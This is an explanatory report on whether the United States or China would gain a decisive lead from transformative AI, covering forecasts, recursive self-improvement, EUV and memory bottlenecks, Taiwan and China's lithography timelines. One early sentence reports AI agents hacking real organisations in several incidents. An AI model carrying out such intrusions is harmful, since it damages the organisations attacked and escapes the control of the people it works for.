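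Most of these dates favour the United States, but they come from people who expect AI to advance quickly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that this is a small circle and that other experts dispute many of its premises. Its forecasts have also been unstable. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In November, new evidence suggested that AI was speeding up research more than the scenario had predicted for that date. Three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4% even in the project's most aggressive forecast.

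An Automated Coder or Superhuman AI Researcher could also arrive years before AI transforms the economy. Top-Expert-Dominating AI comes closest to transformative AI, but the forecasts don't cover how many copies the world could afford to run.

AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. After AI agents hacked real organisations in several incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. With a one-year delay, transformative AI would probably still be invented within the period that favours the United States, but a much longer delay might push it past that period, especially if China kept building fabs. Lifland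 and colleagues want a pause anyway, followed by an international agreement, because they don't think companies are on track to make such systems safe.

### How a short lead could become decisive

Recursive self-improvement is AI designing and building its own successor without human help. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how it could begin gradually. A company hands some of its programming and experiments to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner. That model does more of the work, so the one after it arrives even sooner.

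Self-improving AI could greatly increase the value of a head start. Suppose China is six months behind, and self-improving AI makes research 25 times as fast, as in AI Futures Project's extreme case. By the time China's AI starts improving itself, the American laboratory will have made more than 12 years of progress at the old rate, and China's systems will be far less capable. If research only doubled in speed, six months would produce only one year of progress at the old rate, and the lead would probably not be decisive.

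Anthropic expects computing power to reinforce this. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments and find better algorithms, which then get more out of every chip. It thinks an advantage in chips will turn into a lasting lead in AI as models take over more of the research. Better algorithms could also speed up deployment by letting existing chips run more copies of a model. A burst of research would do much less for fabs, which take years to build however good the design is. A six-month head start might therefore bring better software and cyberweapons well before a larger industrial economy.

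Some evidence now suggests that a weak version of the loop has begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on an 11-week investigation by the nonprofit, which had unusual access to Anthropic's data and staff. METR estimates that scores on an index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the reason. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it saw no major bottleneck to further progress.

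In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is AI roughly doubling the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

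The evidence is weaker than those conclusions suggest. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Most of the tests have clear answers, unlike much real research. Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone don't clearly show a lasting acceleration, though one appears when its unreleased models are counted. Humans also still direct the research, so this is not yet full recursive self-improvement.

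METR found that employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, yet the company's progress had only about doubled. The employees may have exaggerated, and the newest model had had little time to affect results. But the difference could also be because researchers were waiting for chips to run their experiments. If chips are limiting progress, the country with more of them would gain more from automating research.

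The American lead might be larger than public comparisons show, because Chinese companies can't distil a model that nobody outside its developer can use. METR learned of three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026. But Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models, and they might not need distillation. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trained a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model itself. China could then start its own loop almost at once. It would fall behind again if progress depended mainly on chips, but the theft could erase most of the American lead if good ideas mattered more.

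## The case that being first matters little

The two sides described above disagree about which country will be first, but both assume that the winner gains a lasting advantage. Other people doubt this. Some expect AI to spread so slowly that a head start of a year or two would hardly matter. Others think a rival would catch up before the winner could do much with its lead.

### Electricity, cars and bombs

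Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that electricity and cars didn't change the balance of power, because there were many steps between the first prototype and widespread use, so other countries had time to catch up. Thomas Edison got rich, but his inventions didn't especially help America, and every developed country now has electricity. The companies that Karl Benz and Henry Ford founded are still important, but so is Toyota.

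Alexander accepts that countries sometimes race for weapons. The United States was the only nuclear power for just a few years, but that was long enough to win the Second World War. He thinks nuclear weapons are unusual, though, because a country either has them or doesn't. A country that falls behind in stealth bombers just has slightly less stealthy ones. He thinks AI is more like the bombers, because a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI. It might lose a war that came at the wrong time, but otherwise it could steal the technology and catch up.

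One problem with these examples is that transformative AI is supposed to matter as much as the whole industrial revolution, and industrialising first did bring power. Britain did so, and its steamships helped it defeat a far more populous China in the First Opium War of 1839–42. But Britain was decades ahead of China by then. Countries that followed Britain more closely did well. The United States had overtaken it in manufacturing by 1900, and Germany had by 1913. This suggests that being very late is dangerous, but being second is not.

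Alexander makes an exception for a sudden takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a country six months behind finds its rival already has fusion power and starships. He was sceptical of this when he wrote the post, because a shortage of computing power often limits progress. He has since helped write *AI 2027*, in which AI greatly speeds up its own development, so he presumably takes the exception more seriously now.

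He argues that even after a takeoff, it might not matter much who had won. There would be so much wealth that almost any ruler who wasn't a sadist could let everyone live well, and he thinks Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all meet that standard. This is the weakest part of his case, because it depends on the winner's goodwill. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think it reasonable to fear that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and add that an American monopoly could also produce a dictator.

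### Decades of diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with electricity, but they focus more on why electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers. Each industry had to experiment to find out what worked.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could expand road testing only as fast as safety allowed. Even in less dangerous work, AI may have to learn separately in each firm,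 because much of what an organisation knows isn't written down.

If deployment takes 30 years, it hardly matters whether China gets the system a year late. A country that rolled it out in 10% less time would gain three years, which would more than make up for a one-year delay. But it could still matter who deploys first, because a country that reorganised its economy in 20 years instead of 30 might be considerably richer and stronger for at least a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a good reason not to worry much about who invents transformative AI, but a weaker reason not to worry about who deploys it.

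They also leave out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, argues that AI is not spreading through the armed forces as it has through private companies. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk because the company restricted military use of its models. Less than a day later, American forces reportedly used Claude as they began operations in Iran. This shows that an army can start using a new model quickly, but not how much difference the model made.

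In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre called the military contest an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race. AI accounts for only about 1% of the American defence budget, and he thinks the harder task is getting military organisations to adopt it. He expects adoption to be fastest in cyberwarfare, where operations don't depend on supplies reaching a battlefield.

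### What the winner would do with a year

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks what the United States would gain from having AGI a year before China. It might hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale, seek United Nations approval to bomb them, share the system with China to buy it off, or do nothing and enjoy a year of economic growth at 10% or more. Gwern suspects that governments would choose some easier stopgap, and he wants supporters of a race to say which plan they expect and who would carry it out. He doesn't accept "ask the AGI" as an answer, because the only plans that would work may be ones that people have already refused to consider.

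The last option would gain less than it seems to. An economy that grew by 10% in a year instead of 2% would end the year about 8% larger. That is a lot of money, but it wouldn't let the United States dominate China.

Gwern compares this with the Manhattan Project, which the United States began in order to get the bomb before Hitler did. Germany turned out to have no serious rival project, but once America had the bomb, other countries wanted it too. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, four years after the first American test. John von Neumann wanted to bomb Moscow before that could happen. Gwern thinks this plan could have preserved the monopoly but was never going to be carried out. The American monopoly is a good precedent for a lead that its holder could not make permanent. But unlike the bomb, AI may help design better versions of itself.

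Rivals might also catch up faster this time. According to another Lawfare article, new weapons spread quickly even before computers, and digital technology is easier to copy. But the chips that run AI are much harder to copy. The United States might therefore keep its lead in knowledge for only a few months, but its lead in AI workers could last several years.

A much stronger country also can't always impose its will. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that the United States failed to get the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far more powerful. Iraq is a doubtful example, since the Americans did remove Saddam Hussein. But China has nuclear weapons and an economy comparable in size to America's, so it would be much harder to coerce than any of those countries.

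### Whether China is racing

Gwern also remarks that a race is easy to win if only one side is racing. China's published plans suggest that it may not be racing. The government's AI+ Initiative encourages industries to use AI and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. On AGI, the latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a press article saying that Xi has said little about AGI and wants the industry to be "strongly oriented toward applications".

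China's behaviour mostly fits its plans. Neither the AI Futures Project nor Transformer finds a concerted effort to pool computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, but Chinese companies invest far less in it than American ones. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, though they cited a contrary NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about it.

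China is still competing for influence. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) describes as a response to Washington's public commitment to winning. A government's publications are also limited evidence of its intentions. It could be planning something in secret, although a project that used much of the country's computing power would be hard to hide.

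China's aims could also change. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have too few advanced chips and too little money for it to make sense to bet everything on AGI. If she is right, the laboratories might become more ambitious once they had more of both. Gwern expects Xi to declare a national emergency as soon as the Americans show that AGI is possible. China's present aims are therefore a reason to expect Americans to invent AGI first, but they are little evidence of how fast China would react.

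### How Washington came to see a race

Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China announced it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, cited China when they pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large contracts.

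In 2021 a US national commission chaired by Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, warned that the country would probably lose its leadership in AI within a decade unless it acted, as Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* recounts. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, senior officials in the Biden administration became more worried that AGI was close and that the first country to build it would dominate permanently. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely found that the commission's report cited no evidence that the Chinese government wanted AGI for a decisive advantage.

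The Trump administration still talks about a race, but often defines winning as something other than reaching AGI first. Several of its officials don't expect AGI soon. Trump's adviser David Sacks said that America would win if the world ran on American technology instead of Chinese. Wanting to reach AGI first is a reason to keep chips from China, a policy Anthropic has argued for. Those who want to sell the most technology have a reason to let China buy chips, as Nvidia has argued it should be able to. Both companies say their preferred policy would help America win.

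Nearly everyone in this history has something to gain from the idea of a race, which is a reason to check their claims, though they could still be true. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also supported some of the think tanks that influenced Biden's policy.

How the race is defined matters, because a country can win one race and lose another. Asia Society points out that the lead on AI benchmarks changes monthly and brings no lasting advantage. It thinks competition between platforms is different, because the outcome depends on how many people adopt each one. A country whose models became the standard might keep its customers for years, even if another country had built such models first.

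### Why a lead might still be decisive

Some supporters of a race have an answer for Gwern. In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer to share the economic benefits with countries that supported it. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead large enough that America could use part of it to make AI safe and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan assumes China would let America pull ahead without attacking, and would then either accept American terms or have its government overthrown with acceptable losses.

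A one-year lead in AI might be decisive if AI could make nuclear weapons useless. Some analysts worry that it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defence. China could then no longer rely on its nuclear weapons to protect it while it caught up. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. The United States would also have to build the sensors and interceptors. If that took ten years, a one-year lead would not decide much, unless AI had also made manufacturing far faster.

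But being first could matter a great deal without being decisive. Mateusz doubts that America could soon use AI to dominate the world, but accepts that it might gain a stronger position in negotiations or a much better chance of winning a war. Most governments would value either advantage highly.

### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough in AI's abilities wouldn't be evidence against their view, because they already expect progress to continue. In a post on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say that disappointment with GPT-5 isn't evidence for it either. Proving them wrong would take hospitals, law firms and factories reorganising around AI within a few years. They admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that a weak form of this has begun,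 but so far it has sped up research, which is not the part Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow.

They have also made two predictions that are easier to test. They don't think AI will do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI systems are more persuasive than expert humans. That casts some doubt on the second prediction but doesn't refute it, because it is much easier to persuade people to do something harmless than something that hurts them.

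Alexander's comparison with stealth bombers would fail if small delays started to have large effects. The first sign might be a growing gap between American and Chinese models as AI took over more of the research. People who expect a decisive lead should become less confident if American laboratories automate most of their research and China stays only a few months behind, if China steals a leading model and soon runs it widely, or if AI strengthens cyberdefences as fast as it improves attacks. The nuclear question will be harder to settle in advance, because a government that had learned to find every enemy submarine would probably keep that secret.

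## How many AI chips the US and its allies can make

American companies design most of the world's AI chips but depend on allies to make them. The most advanced processors come mainly from Taiwan and the memory mainly from South Korea. The machines that print the finest layers of both come from ASML, a Dutch company. Later this decade, those machines may become the scarcest part of the supply chain. ASML's output would then limit how fast the world's AI computing power can grow, and therefore how fast the United States can deploy a new system.

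Dylan Patel argues in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that this will happen by 2028 or 2029. The scarce input has changed almost every year so far. It was once the packaging that joins processors to memory, and later electricity and data centres, but these are fairly simple to add. Chipmakers also met demand by shifting some capacity from phones and PCs to AI, but they have little left to shift because Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix.

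### Three and a half machines per gigawatt

The industry often measures AI computing power by the electricity it draws. Patel estimates that filling a one-gigawatt data centre with Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of memory.

A 3 nm wafer goes through lithography about 70 times, and about 20 of those exposures use EUV. The 3 nm wafers for a gigawatt of chips therefore need 1.1 million EUV exposures, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. Patel assumes an EUV machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which comes to about 590,000 exposures a year. Making a gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about 3.5 machines.

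Patel expects ASML to make about 70 machines a year. If half of them are used to make AI chips, each year's machines would raise the world's annual output of AI chips by about ten gigawatts. Machines installed earlier keep working, so these gains add up. If the world made 20 gigawatts of AI chips in 2026, which is roughly what Patel expects American data centres to add, it could make 30 in 2027 and 60 in 2030. Sam Altman wants 52 gigawatts a year for OpenAI alone by 2030.

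The US and its allies could make more AI chips if AI took EUV capacity from other products. Patel expects about 700 EUV machines by the end of the decade, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if none were used for phones or laptops. The energy consultancy Enverus estimates that AI used 20–25% of the world's EUV exposures in 2025 and will use only about 30% in 2030. On Patel's figures, a 30% share would produce 60 gigawatts a year, the same as in the worked example.

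Enverus itself forecasts only 25 gigawatts in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. Some of the difference may arise because Enverus and Epoch AI count different things. Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of AI chips by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling. If Enverus counts only the chips, its 25 gigawatts would need about 60 gigawatts of data centre capacity.

ASML plans to expand faster than Patel forecast. It shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for 2026 at about 65, planned 30% more for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Those increases would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). Patel had expected 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 by 2030. If half of the 110 machines made AI chips, they would add about 16 gigawatts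 to yearly output instead of ten.

In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the company's planned supply would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to dpa-AFX's *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026). ASML is looking for ways to expand by more than 30% in 2028.

The speed of the machines is a larger uncertainty than their number. ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour, about three times the 75 that Patel assumes. That rating is for a fairly low dose of light, and many layers need more, which takes longer. Older machines are also slower. SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, once estimated that a fab with ten machines could produce only about 15,000 3 nm wafers a month, or about 40 exposures an hour per machine. Machines have improved since then, so 75 isn't absurdly low. But if new machines averaged 150, a gigawatt would need fewer than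 two of them, and the worked example would give about 20 gigawatts instead of ten.

### From gigawatts to AI workers

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that running them all would take about 30 gigawatts. That is about 670,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Newer chips do more computation with the same power. A Rubin is about five times as fast as an H100 at one common kind of arithmetic, according to Patel's figures. If a Rubin draws two to three times as much power, a gigawatt of Rubins would match about 1.3 million H100s.

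How many AI workers these chips could run depends on how much computing each worker needs. According to Fighter's World's *How Many Digital Workers Could Future AI Deploy?*, Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI on about 480,000 H100-equivalents running models for users and performing a total of about 10²⁵ operations a day, or about 240 trillion a second per chip. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes that a digital employee produces 100 tokens a second, or 57.6 million in a 160-hour month.

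The table uses these figures. The shares of chips in use and the operations per token are assumptions, chosen to give a cautious case and an optimistic one.

| Per gigawatt | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 670,000 | 1.3 million |
| Share used for inference | 40% | 80% |
| Share of those busy at any moment | 50% | 80% |
| Operations per token | 1 trillion | 100 billion |
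| Tokens a second per busy chip | 240 | 2,400 |
| Tokens a second per worker | 100 | 100 |
| AI workers running at once | about 320,000 | about 20 million |

The cases differ by a factor of about 60, mostly because nobody knows how large the model would be. Published estimates differ almost as much. 01.me estimated the world's AI workforce at 6.8 million in early 2026, when about 16 million H100-equivalents were running. That is about 290,000 workers per gigawatt, close to the low case, although 01.me assumes each worker works 40 hours a week. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI is equivalent to about 15 per inference chip, close to the 19 in the high case.

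Ten more gigawatts would therefore add between 3 million and 200 million AI workers. Milkweed's *Compute as People* puts the number of human knowledge workers at about a billion. An AI that ran nonstop would also work about four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week.

Whether chips limit deployment depends on where in this range the true figure falls. Suppose that transforming the American economy took 50 million AI workers, or about one for every three employed Americans. In the high case they would need 2.5 gigawatts, far less than American companies already have, so chips would not limit deployment. In the low case they would need about 160 gigawatts, which the United States would have around the end of 2030 if chip output grew as in the worked example and the country kept getting 72% of it. A transformative system might also need much more computing per worker than today's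 models, in which case the shortage would last well into the 2030s.

### Why new capacity takes years

TSMC announced its first advanced fab in Arizona in May 2020, began building it in 2021 and started volume production in late 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement. It builds faster in Taiwan, where it broke ground on Fab 18 in Tainan in January 2018 and was making 5 nm chips in volume by mid-2020.

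A fab usually needs another year or so to install the rest of its machines and improve its yield. Including planning, a fab therefore takes roughly four years to go from decision to full output in Taiwan, and was on track to take five or six in Arizona. TSMC's later American fabs may take less time because the company now has contractors, permits and trained staff there. But if a company ordered a fab only after transformative AI arrived, it would probably not get full output for at least four years.

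TSMC originally planned to make 20,000 wafers a month at its first Arizona site. A 3 nm fab of that size could supply just over four gigawatts of AI chips a year, so the worked example would require two or three new fabs every year, as well as the memory for the chips.

Each fab needs EUV machines, and ASML can't easily build them faster because their parts are hard to make. Few people know how to make the mirrors, which come from Zeiss. The light source, made in San Diego, drops tiny beads of tin and hits each one three times with a laser, so that the tin gives off EUV light. Two stages, one holding the photomask and one holding the wafer, accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the force of gravity, yet the machine has to place each layer within about 3 nanometres of the last. Patel says more than ten thousand suppliers contribute to the machines.

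According to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of ASML's July call with analysts, the company can make its planned output increases for 2027 and 2028 in its existing clean rooms. Parts and skilled workers are therefore more likely to limit its growth.

Patel also blames a lack of conviction. Each company in the supply chain is less sure than its customer that demand will last, so Nvidia plans for slightly fewer chips than AI laboratories ask for, and its suppliers plan for fewer still. ASML has had less reason to hurry because it has never raised prices by more than its machines improved. Higher prices will start to take effect in 2027.

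The doubts seem to be fading, as some customers already want to reserve machines for 2029 and 2030. ASML is on course to raise its EUV output by almost half in 2026. That is faster than Patel's account suggests, but the increase partly uses capacity ASML already had, since it sold 53 EUV machines in 2023.

Faster production would still take years to change the total number of machines much. If ASML reached 110 machines a year in 2028 and stayed there, the world would have only about 50 more in 2030 than Patel expects. If ASML kept expanding production by 30% a year, the world would have about 160 more than he expects, which by his figures could make another 45 gigawatts of chips a year.

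### Memory will run short first

EUV machines probably won't be the main limit on AI chip production before 2028. Patel thinks memory and the clean rooms needed to make it are scarcer for now, while Enverus points to packaging.

High-bandwidth memory is stacked DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, but it needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. Almost all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. They started again only after AI had driven up memory prices, and Patel expects no significant new fab capacity until late 2027 or 2028. Until then, they will have little room for new machines, even if ASML can deliver them.

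AI companies can get more memory in the meantime by outbidding other buyers. Patel estimates that memory accounts for about 30% of the $600 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026. Consumer devices still used more than half of the world's memory in March, so AI companies have room to buy much more. The 12 gigabytes in an iPhone now cost Apple about $150, up from about $50. Makers of cheap phones have a harder time absorbing the increase, and Patel expects smartphone sales to fall from 1.1 billion a year to 500 or 600 million in 2027. If the United States urgently wanted to run a transformative system, the memory shortage would hurt phone buyers before it hurt AI companies.

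Chip designers can't easily replace high-bandwidth memory with ordinary DRAM, because the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. One stack of the newest high-bandwidth memory delivers about 2,500 gigabytes a second, while ordinary DRAM along the same stretch of the chip's edge delivers at most about 128.

They could run the models more slowly instead. Patel thinks Anthropic could make its Opus 4.6 model four or five times cheaper by roughly halving its speed, because each chip could then serve many more users at once. He says nobody wants a slow model. That may be true while companies can buy a fast one, but in a severe shortage many would prefer a slow AI worker to none.

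### Getting more from fewer machines

Some chipmakers can increase output without waiting for new machines, because ASML also sells upgrades that make installed ones faster. These upgrades sold so well in the third quarter of 2026 that ASML's service business took in about €400 million more than it had forecast. A new model due in early 2027 will expose up to 260 wafers an hour, 13% more than the current one. If upgrades made every EUV machine in the world 10% faster, the gain would equal 25 to 30 new machines, or about five months of ASML's output. Patel's estimate is probably too low because, for simplicity, it leaves out such improvements.

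Chipmakers could also return to 7 nm, which can be made with immersion DUV machines instead of EUV. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested this to Dylan Patel, pointing out that Nvidia's 7 nm A100 does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic as the much newer B100. That seems a tolerable loss if enough old fabs are available. ASML can make about 130 immersion DUV machines in 2026, twice its output of standard EUV machines, and plans 30% more for 2027.

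Dylan Patel replied that the real loss would be much larger. A big model runs on many chips at once, and data moves at least ten times faster within a chip than between chips. Older chips each have less computing power, so more of the data has to move between them. He says Nvidia's Blackwell chips run some models about 20 times faster than its older Hopper chips, though they do arithmetic only two or three times faster.

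But Hopper and Blackwell use practically the same manufacturing process. The twentyfold gain therefore came mostly from better design and networking, and engineers could apply some of those improvements to a new 7 nm chip. Patel accepts this and thinks companies may resort to 7 nm if they become desperate enough. Such chips would use more electricity for the same work, so they would make sense only where power was easier to get than chips.

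More efficient models could expand deployment more than either of these. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of performance has been falling thirteenfold a year, faster than the cost of electricity, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell. If that continued for even one year after the invention, it would expand deployment more than several years of new EUV machines would.

So far companies have used much of the saving for better models. Patel finds that nearly all the revenue goes to the best models, and that an H100 is worth more than it was three years ago because it can now run a more useful model. If a transformative system were good enough for most jobs, firms might instead keep the quality the same and use the saving to run more copies.

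Efficiency would also help China. If both countries needed a thirteenth as many chips, the United States would still have several times as many as China, but both might have enough. The outcome would then depend more on which country's organisations adopted the system faster.

### Taiwan and rare earths

A war or blockade over Taiwan could cut off most of the supply of advanced AI processors at once. Much of the new capacity is still going to Taiwan, which accounted for 32% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 31% for South Korea and 13% for the United States. TSMC plans to eventually have about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and beyond in Arizona, but building that capacity will take years.

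China could stop Taiwan's fabs without damaging them by cutting off the island's fuel. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and usually stores less than two weeks' worth of liquefied natural gas, its largest source of electricity. An invasion probably wouldn't give China working fabs, because they depend on Taiwanese engineers, the ASML staff who work beside them, and foreign parts and materials. Fabs in other countries would be disrupted too, because Samsung and Intel also use supplies from Taiwan.

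The chips already in American data centres would keep working, so the United States would not lose its lead overnight. But Milkweed reports that the world's AI computing power has been doubling every year. If that growth would otherwise have continued, a year without new chips would leave the United States with half the computing power it had expected, and three years would leave it with an eighth. The actual loss would be smaller, because Arizona and South Korea would still make some chips.

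China also buys chips from TSMC, and a war would disrupt its trade and industry. But China makes a larger share of its AI chips at home than the US does, so its computing power might keep growing while America's stalled. A war could therefore let China deploy transformative AI first, even if American companies had invented it and had far more chips at that point.

China's control over rare earths threatens the supply of chipmaking machines more than the supply of chips. Rare earths are used in the magnets that move the stages in lithography machines and in coatings that protect other chipmaking equipment. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods containing even traces of certain Chinese rare earths, with case-by-case reviews for advanced chips and the equipment to make them. A month later it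 suspended the rules for a year as part of a trade truce with the United States.

A complete cut-off of rare earths from China could delay new EUV machines and might eventually leave working fabs short of replacement parts. But each machine needs only a small amount, so companies can stockpile rare earths far more easily than wafers or mirrors. Building refineries outside China would take years, though it would not require anything as hard to make as an EUV machine. Installed machines would keep running in the meantime, so a ban might take a year or more to reduce the supply of AI chips, whereas a blockade of Taiwan could do so within weeks.

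## When China can build its own lithography machines

China prints its most advanced chips on immersion DUV machines from ASML, and it can't buy EUV machines. If it learned to build both kinds, the United States and its allies would lose their strongest means of limiting how many AI chips China can make. China would then have a better chance of deploying transformative AI first if it were invented late rather than early.

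With its own immersion DUV machines, China could make more chips of roughly the quality it makes today, even if allied governments stopped ASML from selling or servicing machines there. Having its own EUV machines would also let it make better chips, at the 5 nm node and beyond.

### A forecast from ASML's history

In June 2026, AI Futures Project and the online publication The Substrate published one of the few detailed public forecasts. It estimates when Chinese immersion DUV machines good enough for the 7 nm node, and Chinese EUV machines good enough for 5 nm, will enter large-scale commercial use. A machine that only makes a few working chips in a laboratory doesn't count.

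ASML is almost the only precedent. No other company sells EUV machines, and in 2024 ASML had 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV. The forecast therefore uses two methods to estimate when China would reach each milestone if it moved at the same pace as ASML and its customers.

The industry-level method counts from the start of an industry's efforts. Nikon delivered the first DUV machine for research in 1988, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production with immersion DUV in 2018, 30 years later. China's effort began in 2002 with the founding of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which the state chose to develop DUV machines. Adding 30 years gives 2032.

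The product-level method matches China's best machine to an old ASML machine. In 2025 SMIC was reportedly testing a 28 nm prototype from Yuliangsheng, a young company whose parent, SiCarrier, grew out of Huawei. AI Futures Project thinks the prototype was about as good as ASML's 2007 machines. ASML had a machine capable of 7 nm eight years later, so at the same pace China would have one in 2033.

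| Milestone | Method | Chinese starting point | Time the original took | Chinese date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm immersion DUV | Industry | 2002, SMEE founded | 30 years (1988–2018) | 2032 |
| 7 nm immersion DUV | Industry | 2011, SMEE's first DUV machine | 27 years (1991–2018) | 2038 |
| 7 nm immersion DUV | Product | 2025, Yuliangsheng prototype | 8 years (2007–2015) | 2033 |
| 7 nm immersion DUV | Product | 2025, Yuliangsheng prototype | 11 years (2007–2018) | 2036 |
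| 5 nm EUV | Industry | 2015, "Made in China 2025" plan | 23 years (1997–2020) | 2038 |
| 5 nm EUV | Industry | 2021, Huawei and others step up work | 23 years (1997–2020) | 2044 |
| 5 nm EUV | Product | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 12 years (2008–2020) | 2037 |
| 5 nm EUV | Product | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 14 years (2006–2020) | 2039 |

The midpoint of each range serves as the median. Both methods give about 2035 for immersion DUV, while for EUV they give 2041 and 2038. The project offers these dates as starting points to adjust earlier or later based on other evidence. But according to the project, predicting either milestone in the 2020s requires a strong justification.

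### How much one company's history can tell

The EUV dates depend heavily on where one starts counting. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, a history from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, dates the first basic research to 1981. China doesn't have to repeat that research, so it would be unreasonable to count from then, which would move the earliest industry-level date from 2038 to 2054. China can probably skip some of the later work too, in which case even 23 years is too long.

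The estimate also depends on a judgement about which ASML machine China's 2025 prototype matches. ASML says it built its first working EUV prototype in 2001. If China's prototype is no better than that one, the product-level date becomes 2044. If it is as good as ASML's first full prototype, from 2010, the date becomes 2035. AI Futures Project rejects the 2010 match because the Chinese machine relies mostly on foreign parts.

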